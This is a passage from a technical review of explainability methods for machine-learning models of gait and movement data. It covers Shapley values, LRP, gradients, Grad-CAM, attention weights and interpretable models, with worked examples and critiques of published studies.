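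Martin and Haufe argue that settling such cases requires knowing what causes what, not just having data. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood sugar test for diabetes. A reading of 125 could mean that the patient has diabetes and ate nothing, or is healthy and ate 100 grams of carbohydrate. A large breakfast therefore makes diabetes a less likely explanation for a high reading, so ordinary Shapley values make carbohydrates look protective. Their variant treats the blood sugar level as if someone had set it from outside, which breaks its link with breakfast, and the carbohydrates then receive no attribution. The same reasoning would remove walking speed from the gait example. But it requires a diagram of causes, which is easy to draw for two inputs and very hard for the 606 values of a pair of force recordings. Without such knowledge, attributions seldom support causal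 claims. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that they become causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state and real data satisfy even more rarely.

There is also evidence against the assumption that attributions at least describe the model. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures in one version of the training data, on half of each in another, and on none in a third. The AUROC of the first group of networks fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test pictures where the watermark no longer indicated the animal, which shows that they relied on it. If attributions describe what a model has learned, they should have assigned the watermark much more importance in these networks than in the others.

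Five attribution settings, including two forms of LRP, highlighted the watermark in all three groups, even for networks that had never seen one in training. The presence of the watermark in a test picture accounted for more than 45% of the variation in the importance assigned to that area, while whether it had indicated the animal during training accounted for at most 3%. The maps resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all.

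The experiment used photographs and ignored the sign of the attributions, so it does not show that maps of gait data fail in the same way. In a force curve, the closest equivalents of a photograph's sharp edges would be the steep rise after heel strike and the steep fall before toe-off. A map that highlights those places might reflect what the model learned or only the shape of the curve. Comparing it with the map of a model trained on shuffled diagnoses would help to tell which.

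## Choosing the input and the model with interpretation in mind

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties through their choice of input and model. Each attribution score belongs to one of the model's inputs, so the input format limits what an explanation can describe. Some models are simple enough for people to interpret without an attribution method.

### What each input format keeps

The same walk can enter a model in several formats.

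| Format | What it keeps | What it discards | Can a clinician read a score attached to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor signal | Every reading, including vibration and noise | Nothing the sensor recorded | Rarely. "Sideways acceleration of the shin sensor at sample 42" has no clinical name and depends on how the sensor sits on the leg |
| Joint-angle curve | The course of each joint's motion | Forces and, after stretching, duration | Yes, as a place in the gait cycle, but not as a relation between two places |
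| Hand-chosen measure | A peak, a range or the time of an event | The rest of the curve | Yes, most easily |
| Automatically generated feature | One of many statistics of a curve | Often, where in the cycle something happened | Often not |
| Principal component | A pattern in which whole curves vary | The smallest variations, which may still matter for the diagnosis | Only after someone draws the pattern |

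Joint angles are easier to read than raw signals, but calculating them from worn sensors adds assumptions. The algorithm used in *Interpretability of Input Representations for Gait Classification* (Dindorf, Teufl and colleagues, 2020) needed body segment lengths, joint centre positions and a calibration of each sensor to its segment. Inertial systems also measure a limb's rotation about its long axis, in the transverse plane, less accurately than its bending and straightening. A high score for ankle rotation could therefore come from a measurement error that differs between the groups.

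Principal component analysis describes each curve as the mean curve plus a weighted sum of patterns, **x** = **m** + Σ *z*ₖ**v**ₖ. The patterns **v**ₖ are the same for everyone, and the model receives only the amounts *z*ₖ. For the vertical force, one pattern might be a flattening of the M shape, so a person with a flat M would have a high value of that component. If the model is linear, its weights *a*ₖ on the components can be converted back into a weight for each point of the curve, **w** = Σ *a*ₖ**v**ₖ, which makes the explanation readable again. A non-linear model has no such fixed weight curve.

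Components can give better accuracy than hand-chosen measures. Slijepcevic, Zeppelzauer and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic Classification of Functional Gait Disorders*, compared the two on force-plate recordings of 279 patients and 161 healthy people. The 52 measures included force peaks, their timing, stride length and walking speed. The 39 components kept 98% of the variation in three force curves and two curves of the point where the pressure acts under the foot. A linear SVM labelled each trial as healthy or as a hip, knee, ankle or heel-bone disorder. Its accuracy was 46.8% with the measures and 54.3% with the components, while choosing the most common class every time would give 31.8%. On the simpler task of telling patients from healthy people, accuracy was 89.5% with the measures and 90.8% with the components, against 87.1% for the most common class. These figures come from a single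 division of the participants into training and test sets, so the 1.3-point gap on the simpler task means little. The 7.5-point gap on the harder task suggests that the 52 measures left out information useful for telling the disorders apart.

### One data set in three formats

Dindorf, Teufl and colleagues compared three formats using data from 27 healthy people and 20 patients about two weeks after a hip replacement. Everyone walked for six minutes with seven sensors on the lower body, and the researchers kept 20 gait cycles per person. The whole-curve format joined 21 angle curves of 100 points each, covering three directions of motion for the pelvis and for both hips, knees and ankles. The simple measures were the maximum, minimum and range of each angle and the differences between the legs. For the automatic format, the program tsfresh calculated thousands of statistics.

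The researchers trained four kinds of model on each format and tested them on people left out of training. They then used LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction, to explain the most accurate model for each format. To describe the whole group, they averaged the absolute values of the LIME scores over five cycles per person.

| Format | Inputs | Mean accuracy | What LIME ranked highest |
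|---|---|---|---|
| Whole curves | 2,100 | 95.88% | Ankle rotation on the operated side, especially at initial contact and in mid stance; the greatest bending and straightening of both knees and of the operated hip |
| Simple measures | 74 | 97.38% | Forward and backward motion of the hip, knee and pelvis; ankle rotation |
| Automatic features | 8,349 | 100% | Forward and backward motion of the knee and ankle; rotation of the hip, knee and pelvis |

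The differences in accuracy are smaller than they look. The five test sets held 800 cycles in total, so the three models made 33, 21 and 0 errors. Because each person contributed 20 cycles, two unusual walkers could account for all of the weakest model's errors. The researchers also filtered the simple and automatic features for relevance to the diagnosis. They report one set of features for all 940 cycles, which suggests that the filtering used the test people's data too. That would favour those two formats.

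The most accurate format was also the hardest to interpret. Its highest-ranked features were yes-or-no tests of whether a curve's standard deviation exceeds a set fraction of its range. A "yes" means roughly that the joint spends much of the cycle near its extreme positions, which clinicians don't usually measure. Dindorf, Teufl and colleagues recommend whole curves and simple measures for clinical use.

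Using both the curves and the simple measures revealed more than using either alone. On the curves, LIME marked the hip's greatest bending and greatest straightening as two separate places. Among the simple measures, the range of hip motion, which is the difference between those two values, ranked high. The curve model may therefore have compared the two places, which its LIME map could not show. The range of pelvic motion ranked high only among the simple measures.

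SPM found significant group differences in all the highlighted parts of the curves. But it found them in most of the movements, so a map that highlighted places at random would often have passed this check too.

The patients were also older and heavier than the healthy people, averaging 57.8 years and 84 kg against 24.6 years and 70 kg. All three models could have learned to tell young walkers from older ones, and the researchers say they cannot rule this out. Age might also explain why the knee on the side without surgery ranked so high.

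### What stretching does to timing

Stretching each step or cycle to the same number of points removes its duration. Suppose two people reach their first force peak 0.12 seconds after heel strike, but one has a stance phase of 0.6 seconds and the other 0.8 seconds. On the stretched curves, the peaks fall at 20% and 15% of stance, so the person with the longer stance seems to load the leg earlier. A model can use the real durations only if it receives them as separate inputs.

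Stretching also leaves the events inside the step misaligned, and a point-by-point score then turns a shift in time into an apparent difference in height. Let *g*(*t*) be the reference curve, and let a patient's curve have the same shape but run δ points later. The difference at each point is

*g*(*t* − δ) − *g*(*t*) ≈ −δ*g*′(*t*),

the delay multiplied by the slope. If the vertical force rises from zero to 1.1 body weights over the first 20% of stance, the average slope is 0.055 body weights per point. A delay of two points then makes the patient's force about 0.11 body weights lower throughout the rise, while at the peak, where the slope is zero, there is almost no difference. A map of a linear model could highlight the rise as "low force" although the patient loads the leg just as heavily, only slightly later.

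Group tests have the same problem. Pataky, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *Simultaneously assessing amplitude and temporal effects in biomechanical trajectories*, simulated curves with a single hump. In one data set, the hump was equally high in both groups but centred near 55% in one and 50% in the other. The usual test found a significant difference from about 30% to 50%, which a reader could easily mistake for a difference in height. In another data set, the hump's height was 20 in one group and 25 in the other, but its position varied from person to person, and the usual test found no significant difference.

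Pataky, Robinson and colleagues then reanalysed estimated forces of a thigh muscle in 27 people with patellofemoral pain and 15 without. The original study had reported a difference in maximum force. After separating timing from height, they found a significant difference only in timing. They associate height mainly with strength and load, and timing mainly with coordination, so a therapist would draw different conclusions from the two results.

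Walking speed alone can produce such shifts. *Timing of gait events affects whole trajectory analyses* (2021) compared two walking speeds after aligning the curves on each of 40 gait events, and the choice of event affected where the differences appeared. This matters when comparing patients with controls, because patients often walk more slowly.

Non-linear registration addresses the problem by stretching some parts of a curve more than others until the peaks and valleys line up. Each curve then becomes an aligned curve plus a warping function that records how far each moment moved. *A Shape-Based Functional Index for Objective Assessment of Pediatric Motor Function* (2025) separates children's arm movements in this way. Giving a model both parts allows separate attributions for height and timing. *Elastic Functional Principal Component Regression* (2018) tested the approach on the vertical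 forces of 93 people with Parkinson's disease and 73 healthy people. All three versions that used registration predicted the disease better than the version without it, and the version based on height did best.

That result does not justify discarding the timing, since another disease might mainly affect it. *Elastic Shape Analysis of Movement Data* (2024) treats the timing of the force peaks as a potentially important part of gait. The alignment also depends on the algorithm, and Pataky, Robinson and colleagues warn that changing the algorithm's settings can create or remove a significant result. A simpler option is to stretch each phase separately. *Exploring the Application of Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* did this for squats, with 54 points for the way down and 47 for the way up.

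### Linear and sparse models

For a linear model, the contributions *w*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ) are exact for a given reference. In the hip-replacement study, a linear SVM was the most accurate model in every format, though it tied with a neural network on the automatic features. The researchers could therefore have calculated its contributions directly instead of approximating them with LIME.

A list of 2,100 weights is still hard to read. Sparse functional discriminant analysis makes the weights vary smoothly along the curve and sets many of them to exactly zero. Yoon, Jeon and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable classification for multivariate gait analysis of cerebral palsy*, applied it to 333 people with cerebral palsy, a movement disorder caused by early disturbances in the brain, and 500 controls. The score is

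*F* = Σⱼ ∫ *X*ⱼ(*t*)βⱼ(*t*) d*t*,

where *X*ⱼ(*t*) is the hip, knee or ankle angle at moment *t* and βⱼ(*t*) is its weight. The method looks for the weights that minimise

½Var(*F*) − *D* + λ Σⱼ ∫ |βⱼ(*t*)| d*t* + τ Σⱼ ∫ βⱼ′(*t*)² d*t*.

*D* is the difference between the two groups' average scores, so the first two terms favour scores that vary little within a group and differ between groups. A larger λ sets more weights to zero, and a larger τ makes them smoother.

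A reader looks for the parts of the gait cycle where the weights are not zero. In the comparison of healthy people with patients, the hip weights stood out in mid swing, at 75–87% of the cycle, and the knee weights stood out near the end of swing, when the knee normally straightens before the foot lands.

The sparse model's accuracy on this task was 92.1%. Functional logistic regression, which also gives a weight curve but without zero regions, reached 93.3% from the ankle angle alone. The difference was larger among patients, as the sparse model classified 18.9% of them as healthy and logistic regression 10.0%. A clinic screening for the disorder might reasonably prefer logistic regression, even though it is harder to interpret.

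The weights can also mislead. The hip weights were small overall, even though the groups' hip curves differed significantly and a sparse model using only the hip angle reached 85.5%, so small weights don't show that patients' hips move normally. As Yoon and colleagues note, a small weight may mean that the hip adds little once the knee and ankle are known. When both penalties are zero, the covariance of the inputs times the weights equals the difference between the group means, so each weight depends on how the inputs vary together. The same equation gives the weight ratio of −1.01 for walking speed in the suppressor example. The penalty may remove a suppressor's weight, but this isn't guaranteed.

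In other passages, Yoon and colleagues read the weights as descriptions of the patients. They take a negative hip weight late in the swing phase to mean that more severely affected patients move using only their hip flexor muscles, but the model's inputs were joint angles, which do not show which muscles are active.

### Small trees and additive models

One can explain a decision tree's label by listing the tests along a person's path from the top to a leaf, but some of those tests may be irrelevant. Suppose a tree first labels everyone who walks slower than 1 metre per second as a patient, then does the same for anyone else whose knee flexion is below 50°. For someone with a speed of 1.2 metres per second and a flexion of 45°, the path includes both tests, but the speed is irrelevant because the label would be "patient" at any speed with that knee flexion. *No silver bullet* shows that explanations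 read off trees can contain any number of such redundant conditions. It recommends computing a set of conditions that guarantees the label but would no longer do so if any were dropped, which is quick for trees.

Overlapping inputs also make a decision tree harder to interpret. *Data-Driven Meta-Analysis and Public-Dataset Evaluation for Sensor-Based Gait Age Estimation* (2025) gives a cadence above 110 steps per minute and a stride time below 1.1 seconds as examples of informative tests in a decision tree for gait. At 110 steps per minute, a stride of two steps takes 1.09 seconds, so these are practically the same test. A reader who didn't do the conversion could mistake them for two independent signs.

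Generalised additive models allow curved relationships but keep the inputs separate: *f*(*x*) = *b* + Σ *g*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ). Each *g*ᵢ is a curve that a clinician can look at. The curve for walking speed, for example, might show the score rising steeply as speed falls below 0.8 metres per second and staying flat above that. Ten measures give ten curves to read, but 606 force values give 606, and fitting can divide an effect arbitrarily between neighbouring points.

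Additive models also cannot represent effects that depend on two inputs together. In the earlier example, a clinician records asymmetry when the loads on the two legs differ, and no additive model of the two loads classifies all four combinations of high and low load correctly. Adding the difference between the two loads as an input solves this and keeps the model readable, but someone has to suspect that the relation matters before they can add it.

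### Attention weights

Some neural networks contain an attention layer, which looks like a built-in explanation. It gives each moment *t* a positive weight α*ₜ*, with the weights adding up to 1, and uses these weights to average the network's internal descriptions **h***ₜ* of those moments. *3D Digital Twin Visualization of Multiclass GRF-Based Gait Disorder Classification* (2026) applies a transformer, a network built around attention, to force curves from both feet. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence for gait analysis* lists a study of 25 healthy men that interpreted attention weights as marking the key time segments for estimating joint torques.

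In a simple network of this kind, the score before the final conversion to a probability is

**θ** · Σ α*ₜ***h***ₜ* = Σ α*ₜ*(**θ** · **h***ₜ*),

where **θ** holds the output layer's weights. The contribution of a moment therefore depends on α*ₜ* and on **θ** · **h***ₜ*. A moment with a weight of 0.6 contributes nothing if **θ** · **h***ₜ* is zero, and it counts against the class if **θ** · **h***ₜ* is negative. The attention weight alone shows neither.

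The description **h***ₜ* may also contain information from other moments. A recurrent network such as an LSTM carries information along the curve, so its description of 60% of stance can include the height of the first force peak, at 20%. High attention at 60% might then reflect that earlier peak.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared attention weights in text models with gradients, which measure how strongly the output reacts to each word. They used a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Across tasks, the average correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for recurrent networks and from 0.48 to 0.84 for simpler networks that process each word separately. This difference fits the idea that shared memory is part of the problem. They also searched for different attention weights that would give the same output. In one negative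 film review, they moved the attention from "waste" to "was", and the prediction stayed at 0.01.

*Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) objects that Jain and Wallace searched for alternative weights separately for each text, so there may be no trained model that would produce them. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) later reported training models with very different attention weights but similar outputs. This worked for text classification, but not for answering questions or judging whether one sentence follows from another. How arbitrary attention weights are therefore depends on the task, and they should be tested on a given gait model before anyone assumes that they explain its predictions.

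### Whether high-stakes decisions call for readable models

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues against using opaque models with added explanations for decisions that can seriously affect someone's life. An explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model, and nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and users cannot tell where. An explanation can also reproduce the model's predictions while relying on different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Journalists approximated its output with a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race, but it may do so only through the correlation of race with age and criminal history.

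Saliency maps are also incomplete because they show which part of the input matters but not how the model uses it. Rudin shows a photograph of a dog whose maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. A saliency map for gait data can fail in the same way if it highlights the force peaks for both "hip disorder" and "knee disorder".

Rudin also argues that readable models need not be less accurate, contrary to common belief. For data with meaningful features, complex and simple models often perform about equally well. A three-rule model based on age and the number of past crimes predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. Reading the models exposed errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions significantly.

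This argument depends on having meaningful features, but movement data begin as curves. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning brought large gains in computer vision, where the inputs are pixels, but thinks even vision models can be made partly readable. The evidence from movement is mixed. Linear SVMs did at least as well as neural networks on the hip-replacement data and the GaitRec subset. For the runners with patellofemoral pain, a convolutional network beat a linear SVM by about six points and a single tree by about 20. *Pilot selection in the era of Virtual reality* (2025) used gaze and control movements to tell novice from expert pilots. A tree with five variables reached 88.9%, and an SVM reached 93.3%.

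*Classifying Daily Activities Needs Posture, Reconstructing Them Needs Motion* (Farahmandi and Blohm, 2026) compared readable and learned features on the same recordings of 77 people performing 16 activities. The readable features were 48 numbers giving the average positions of 16 joints. The learned features were 32 numbers from an autoencoder, a network trained to compress a recording and reconstruct it, and they do not correspond to particular joints. A random forest classifying the activities scored 96.7% with the average positions and 89.3% with the learned features.

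This is weak evidence about deep classifiers, because the autoencoder was small, averaged the movement over time and had not been trained to tell the activities apart. The activities also included crawling and jumping jacks, which are easy to distinguish by average posture. Telling two groups of walkers apart probably depends more on how the movement unfolds, and the average positions contain no information about that. When Farahmandi and Blohm reconstructed the movements from these averages, the figures did not move.

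Another objection is that readable models can mislead too. Linear models assign weight to suppressor variables, and the paths of a tree include irrelevant conditions. People who believe they understand such a model may also be less inclined to check it. The claim that explanations must be wrong applies best to methods that approximate a model with a simpler one. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that an algorithm can calculate Shapley values exactly for tree ensembles. These values still don't show how the inputs work together, however. *Explainable artificial intelligence for gait analysis* cites critics who question whether clinical models need explanations at all, since people trust their own judgement without knowing how their brains produce it.

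These objections weaken the case for always using a readable model, but not the case for trying one first. Many studies still choose the most accurate model and explain it afterwards. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Clinical Decision Support in Gait Analysis* (2026), for example, selected the most accurate network for detecting ankle fractures and then applied layer-wise relevance propagation to it. *Silhouette-Based Gaitomics for Frailty Assessment in Older Adults* (2026) starts from a catalogue of explicit gait measures taken from body outlines. Its models have an average AUROC of 0.647 for three levels of frailty, which is too low to rely on, but the catalogue provides a baseline. If a deep network later does better on the same people, the difference will show how much accuracy is gained by using a model that people cannot read.

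## Tracing a prediction back through the network

Anyone with the file of a trained neural network can look up its weights and compute the value of every unit for a given recording. Several attribution methods use these internal values to work back from the output to the inputs. They are fast, because most of them need only one backward pass through the layers, but they don't work on a program that returns only its predictions.

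### Gradients and integrated gradients

The gradient ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ is the rate at which the output changes when input *i* changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Each time point of each channel is a separate input with its own gradient. In a linear model the gradient is the weight *w*ᵢ, and like a weight it depends on the units of the input.

A gradient describes only how the score responds to very small changes in one recording. Suppose the score for "patient" rises as the second force peak gets lower, but stops rising once the peak is below 1.0 body weights. For a patient with a peak of 0.9, the gradient at the peak is then zero, even though the low peak is the reason for the label. Converting scores into probabilities causes a similar problem. With two classes, the gradient of the probability *p* is *p*(1 − *p*) times the gradient of the score, so at *p* = 0.999 it is about a thousand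 times smaller. Researchers therefore usually explain the score rather than the probability.

Gradient times input, *x*ᵢ · ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ, converts the model's sensitivity to an input into that input's contribution to the prediction. For a linear model without a constant term, it gives *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, the exact contribution relative to a reference of zero. The meaning of zero depends on how the researchers prepared the data. For a force in newtons, zero means the foot is off the ground. If they rescaled each curve to run from −1 to 1, zero is the middle of the range, and a force at that level gets zero attribution however sensitive the model is to it.

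Integrated gradients let the researcher choose the reference input **r**:

IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ(**r** + *t*(**x** − **r**)) d*t*.

The computer moves in small steps along a straight line from **r** to the recording **x**, averages the gradient for each input value over the steps, and multiplies that average by the value's change from **r** to **x**. The resulting scores add up to *f*(**x**) − *f*(**r**). In the second-peak example, a path that starts at the healthy mean of 1.1 crosses the range where the network's output still changes, so the low peak receives a nonzero score. The method needs dozens of gradient calculations, and some of the curves along the path may be unrealistic. Halfway along a path from zero newtons, for example, the force curve has half the normal height, which nobody produces by walking normally.

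### Layer-wise relevance propagation by hand

LRP divides the output score among the units of the layer below, in proportion to what each contributed, and repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the inputs. If unit *i* has the value *a*ᵢ and its connection to unit *j* has the weight *w*ᵢⱼ, its contribution is *z*ᵢⱼ = *a*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ. Its relevance is

*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢⱼ / *z*ⱼ) *R*ⱼ,

where *z*ⱼ is the sum of everything that flows into unit *j*.

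A small network with two inputs and two hidden units shows the steps. It has no biases, which are constants that a network can add to a unit's sum. The relu function replaces negative values with zero.

- *h*₁ = relu(*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂)
- *h*₂ = relu(−*x*₁ + *x*₂)
- *f* = *h*₁ + 2*h*₂

For the inputs (1, 2), the hidden units are 2 and 1, and the output is 4. LRP then works backwards:

1. *h*₁ contributes 2 to the output and *h*₂ contributes 2 × 1 = 2, so each hidden unit has a relevance of 2.
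2. Both inputs contribute 1 to *h*₁, so each receives half of its relevance, which is 1.
3. The inputs contribute −1 and 2 to *h*₂, whose value is 1. They receive −1 times and 2 times its relevance, which is −2 and 4.
4. The totals are 1 − 2 = −1 for *x*₁ and 1 + 4 = 5 for *x*₂. Together they equal the output of 4.

The gradients are 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1 and 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 2.5. Multiplying them by the inputs also gives −1 and 5. LRP and gradient × input agree in any network of this type because an active relu unit passes on its sum unchanged, so the unit's value cancels out of the LRP formula. They still agree when the network has biases, as long as each bias keeps its own share of the relevance, but the inputs' scores then no longer add up to the output.

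LRP and gradient times input differ when the units apply another nonlinear function to their sums. A tanh unit, which squeezes its sum into the range from −1 to 1, turns a sum of 2 into 0.96. LRP multiplies the unit's incoming weights by 0.96/2 = 0.48. The gradient multiplies them by the slope of the tanh curve at 2, which is only 0.07. Gradient times input therefore passes back very little through a unit whose output is near its limit, while LRP still passes back the unit's full relevance.

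They also differ when researchers modify the LRP rule, which they often do because the basic rule can produce large scores of opposite sign. If *x*₁ were 1.9 instead of 1, *h*₂ would add only 0.2 to the output, but the inputs would receive −3.8 and 4 from it. The epsilon rule dampens this effect by adding a small number ε to the size of each denominator, and some relevance is lost along the way. The alpha-beta rule treats positive and negative contributions separately, and its simplest version ignores the negative ones. A flat rule divides a unit's relevance equally among its inputs. Applied to the connections between the inputs and the hidden units, the rules give these results:

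| Method | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic LRP, or gradient times input | −1 | 5 | 4 |
| Epsilon rule with ε = 0.5 | −0.53 | 3.47 | 2.93 |
| Alpha-beta rule, positive contributions only | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Flat rule | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | −1 | 5 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients from (2, 1) | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

*x*₁ gets a negative score under one LRP rule and a positive score under another, so a statement that a study "used LRP" is incomplete unless it names the rule. Setting *x*₁ to zero raises the output from 4 to 5, which agrees with the basic rule's score of −1. Setting *x*₂ to zero lowers the output from 4 to 1. The basic rule suggests a fall of 5, but the actual fall is 3 because *h*₂ switches off as *x*₂ decreases.

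### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, works on convolutional networks and usually looks at the last convolutional layer. Each filter *k* in that layer produces a curve *A*ₖ(*t*), which is high where the filter finds its pattern. Grad-CAM gives each filter the average gradient over the *T* positions in the layer, αₖ = (1/*T*) Σₜ ∂*f*/∂*A*ₖ(*t*), and adds up the weighted curves:

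*M*(*t*) = relu(Σₖ αₖ*A*ₖ(*t*)).

Suppose one filter outputs 4, 1 and 0 in early, middle and late stance, and another outputs 0, 2 and 3. Weighting the filters by their average gradients, 0.5 and −0.2, gives sums of 2.0, 0.1 and −0.6. The map replaces the negative sum with 0, so it doesn't show the late-stance evidence against the class.

The map is also coarse. Many networks shorten the signal between layers. Halving a 101-point signal twice leaves about 25 positions, each standing for about 4% of stance, and the earlier filters have already mixed in neighbouring points. In a one-dimensional network, the first filters usually combine all channels as well, so the map has only one value per moment and cannot separate the knee's contribution from the ankle's.

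| Method | What a score measures | What it needs | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Change in output per small change in the input | A model with derivatives | Every time point and channel |
| Gradient times input | Approximate contribution relative to zero | The same, and a meaningful zero | Every time point and channel |
| Integrated gradients | Contribution relative to a chosen reference | A reference and many gradient calculations | Every time point and channel |
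| LRP | Share of the output score | Access to all layers and a rule for each | Every time point and channel, but coarser under the flat rule |
| Grad-CAM | Support for the class at one place in a late layer | A convolutional layer | Coarse in time, often none between channels |

### Recognising 57 people by their walk

Much of the later work with LRP on movement builds on *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* (2019). The researchers recorded 57 healthy people, 29 women and 28 men with an average age of 23. Each walked barefoot along a 10-metre path 20 times in a single session. Ten cameras tracked 62 markers, and two plates measured the ground reaction forces. Recognising individuals requires the same people in the training and test data, so a subject-wise split was impossible. The researchers instead divided each person's trials among ten parts, trained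 on eight, used one to decide when to stop training, and tested on the last.

The table shows the accuracy in percent for three kinds of input. "Leg flexion" means the bending and straightening of the hips, knees and ankles, without their other directions of motion. The noise column shows the loss of accuracy, measured as before but with weaker noise. The last column shows how much the relevance scores for forces vary. Lower values are better in both of these columns.

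| Model | Forces | All joint angles | Leg flexion | Loss from noise | Variation of relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear network | 95.4 | 100.0 | 91.5 | 40.5 | 4.31 |
| Linear SVM | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 4.0 | 0.31 |
| Perceptron, 64 units per layer | 88.3 | 99.9 | 68.5 | 16.2 | 1.31 |
| Perceptron, 256 units per layer | 96.6 | 100.0 | 89.4 | 8.9 | 0.84 |
| Perceptron, 1,024 units per layer | 98.8 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 5.4 | 0.63 |
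| Convolutional network A | 99.1 | 100.0 | 92.0 | 6.1 | 0.30 |
| Convolutional network C3 | 99.2 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 12.2 | 0.35 |

The linear SVM did at least as well as every deep network on every kind of input, and it was the most robust model in four of the seven noise tests. The deep architectures had a clear advantage in robustness only over the linear network, although the researchers present robustness as their main advantage. On this task, the deep networks offered no clear benefit over the SVM, in which each input's contribution to a prediction is exactly its weight times its value.

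The two linear models differ in how they learned their weights. The SVM's training penalised large weights. The linear network started from random weights, and training changed them only in ways that affected its output on the training data. Movement curves vary in far fewer ways than they have points, so much of the randomness in the starting weights probably remained. This would have little effect on the network's output for clean curves, but more when noise is added.

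Leftover random weights would also explain the last column. For each person and input value, the researchers measured how much the relevance varied across all 20 trials, as a percentage of the relevance signal's typical size. This spread was 30% in convolutional network A and 431% in the linear network. The trials were divided among ten separately trained models, because each trial served as test data only once. One person's steps resemble each other, and relevance in a linear model is weight times input value, so most of the spread must come from differences between the ten sets of weights. A single relevance map from the linear network would therefore have depended mostly on chance differences between training runs.

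A highly accurate model can still produce unstable maps. The largest perceptron in the table recognised everyone without error when given all joint angles, but its relevance varied by 185%. Training a model several times and comparing the maps is an easy way to check for this. Agreement between the maps doesn't prove that they describe the model, since a method that only traced the outline of the curves would also give stable results.

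In the maps, participant 6 stood out for how both ankles straightened late in stance, when the vertical force was also most relevant. The researchers suggest that a clinician could start from such a finding, for example by changing calf strength or prescribing insoles. But this participant was healthy, and the map shows only what distinguishes one person from 56 others, which may not need treatment.

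For most networks, relevance was also similar on the left and right sides at corresponding moments. The researchers take this as a sign that symmetry matters for recognition, but a model that added up evidence from each leg separately would produce the same pattern if a person's habit showed in both legs.

### Whether marker placement could identify people

Two assessors placed the markers in the study, and each participant had the same assessor throughout. Markers stay in place during a single session, so any small placement errors were the same in all 20 of a person's trials. A model could have learned to recognise these errors along with the person's walk.

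A misplaced marker can shift a joint-angle curve up or down by a constant amount. The researchers standardised the joint angles within each trial, which removes such a shift but not a change in the curve's shape. If the markers make the software's knee axis point 5° away from the true one, part of the knee's bending appears as sideways motion. At 60° of flexion the false sideways angle is about 60° × sin 5° ≈ 5°, and the false curve has the same shape as the flexion curve. Standardising would enlarge the false curve if the true sideways motion is small.

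The accuracies are consistent with this suspicion but do not prove it. Nearly all models had perfect accuracy when given joint angles in all three directions, and most did worse when given only bending and straightening. The other two directions contain most of this measurement error, but they also contain real motion that differs between people.

Marker placement cannot be the whole explanation, because the SVM also recognised everyone from the forces, which are measured without markers. The forces could still reflect something specific to that day, such as a person's speed or tiredness. A second session on another day helps distinguish such effects from lasting differences between people. An earlier follow-up by Horst, Mildner and Schöllhorn, which the study cites, reported that individual gait patterns persist over a year.

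Hoitz, von Tscharner and colleagues (2021), in *Individuality decoded by running patterns*, tested this for running. They recorded 50 novice runners, 38 women and 12 men, on two days eight weeks apart. A network trained only on the first day assigned 96.1% of the second day's steps to the right person. An error in marker placement could have helped the network only if it recurred eight weeks later. However, accuracy was below 60% for two runners. The researchers also scaled the curves using each runner's own average and spread, which requires knowing whose step it is, so an identification system could not do this for someone it had not yet identified.

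### What makes runners distinctive

The network for the novice runners used nine joint-angle curves from the right leg and three force curves, all from stance. Relevance was highest in the first 30% of stance. The 200 most relevant of the 1,200 input values all came from five curves: the sideways motion of the hip and knee, the rotation of the hip, the inward and outward tilt of the foot, and the sideways force. Accuracy was about 72% with all but those 200 values set to zero, and 75.3% with all 500 values from the five curves. The other seven curves, which looked unimportant, therefore added about 20 points. The researchers note that early stance may have been important because some participants landed on the heel and others on the forefoot.

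Hoitz, Fraeulin and colleagues (2021), in *Isolating the Unique and Generic Movement Characteristics of Highly Trained Runners*, found nearly the opposite in 20 male triathletes, who each wore 17 inertial sensors. They trained a network on ten steps per athlete from runs before a 90-minute cycling session and tested it on a run afterwards. It identified the athlete correctly from every step. The most relevant values lay mainly in the middle of stance and the middle of swing, and more than half of them described bending and straightening, which had mattered least for the novices.

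The two studies differ in too many ways for the contrast to show how training affects runners. One measured a leg and the forces under it during stance, while the other measured the whole body over the full cycle, without forces. The researchers also averaged the novices' relevance scores across everyone before taking absolute values, so positive and negative scores from different people could cancel. For the triathletes, they took absolute values after averaging within each person.

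The triathlete study describes movements of the spine as one of the unique features of elite runners. The spine accounted for 47% of the most relevant tenth of the values, but also for 46% of the least relevant tenth. The two groups differed only in timing, with the least relevant values clustered just after landing and just before take-off. The study suggests that these low-relevance features are common to good runners and that aspiring professionals could copy them. But a value can also have low relevance because it duplicates another or is mostly noise, and the study had no slower runners for comparison.

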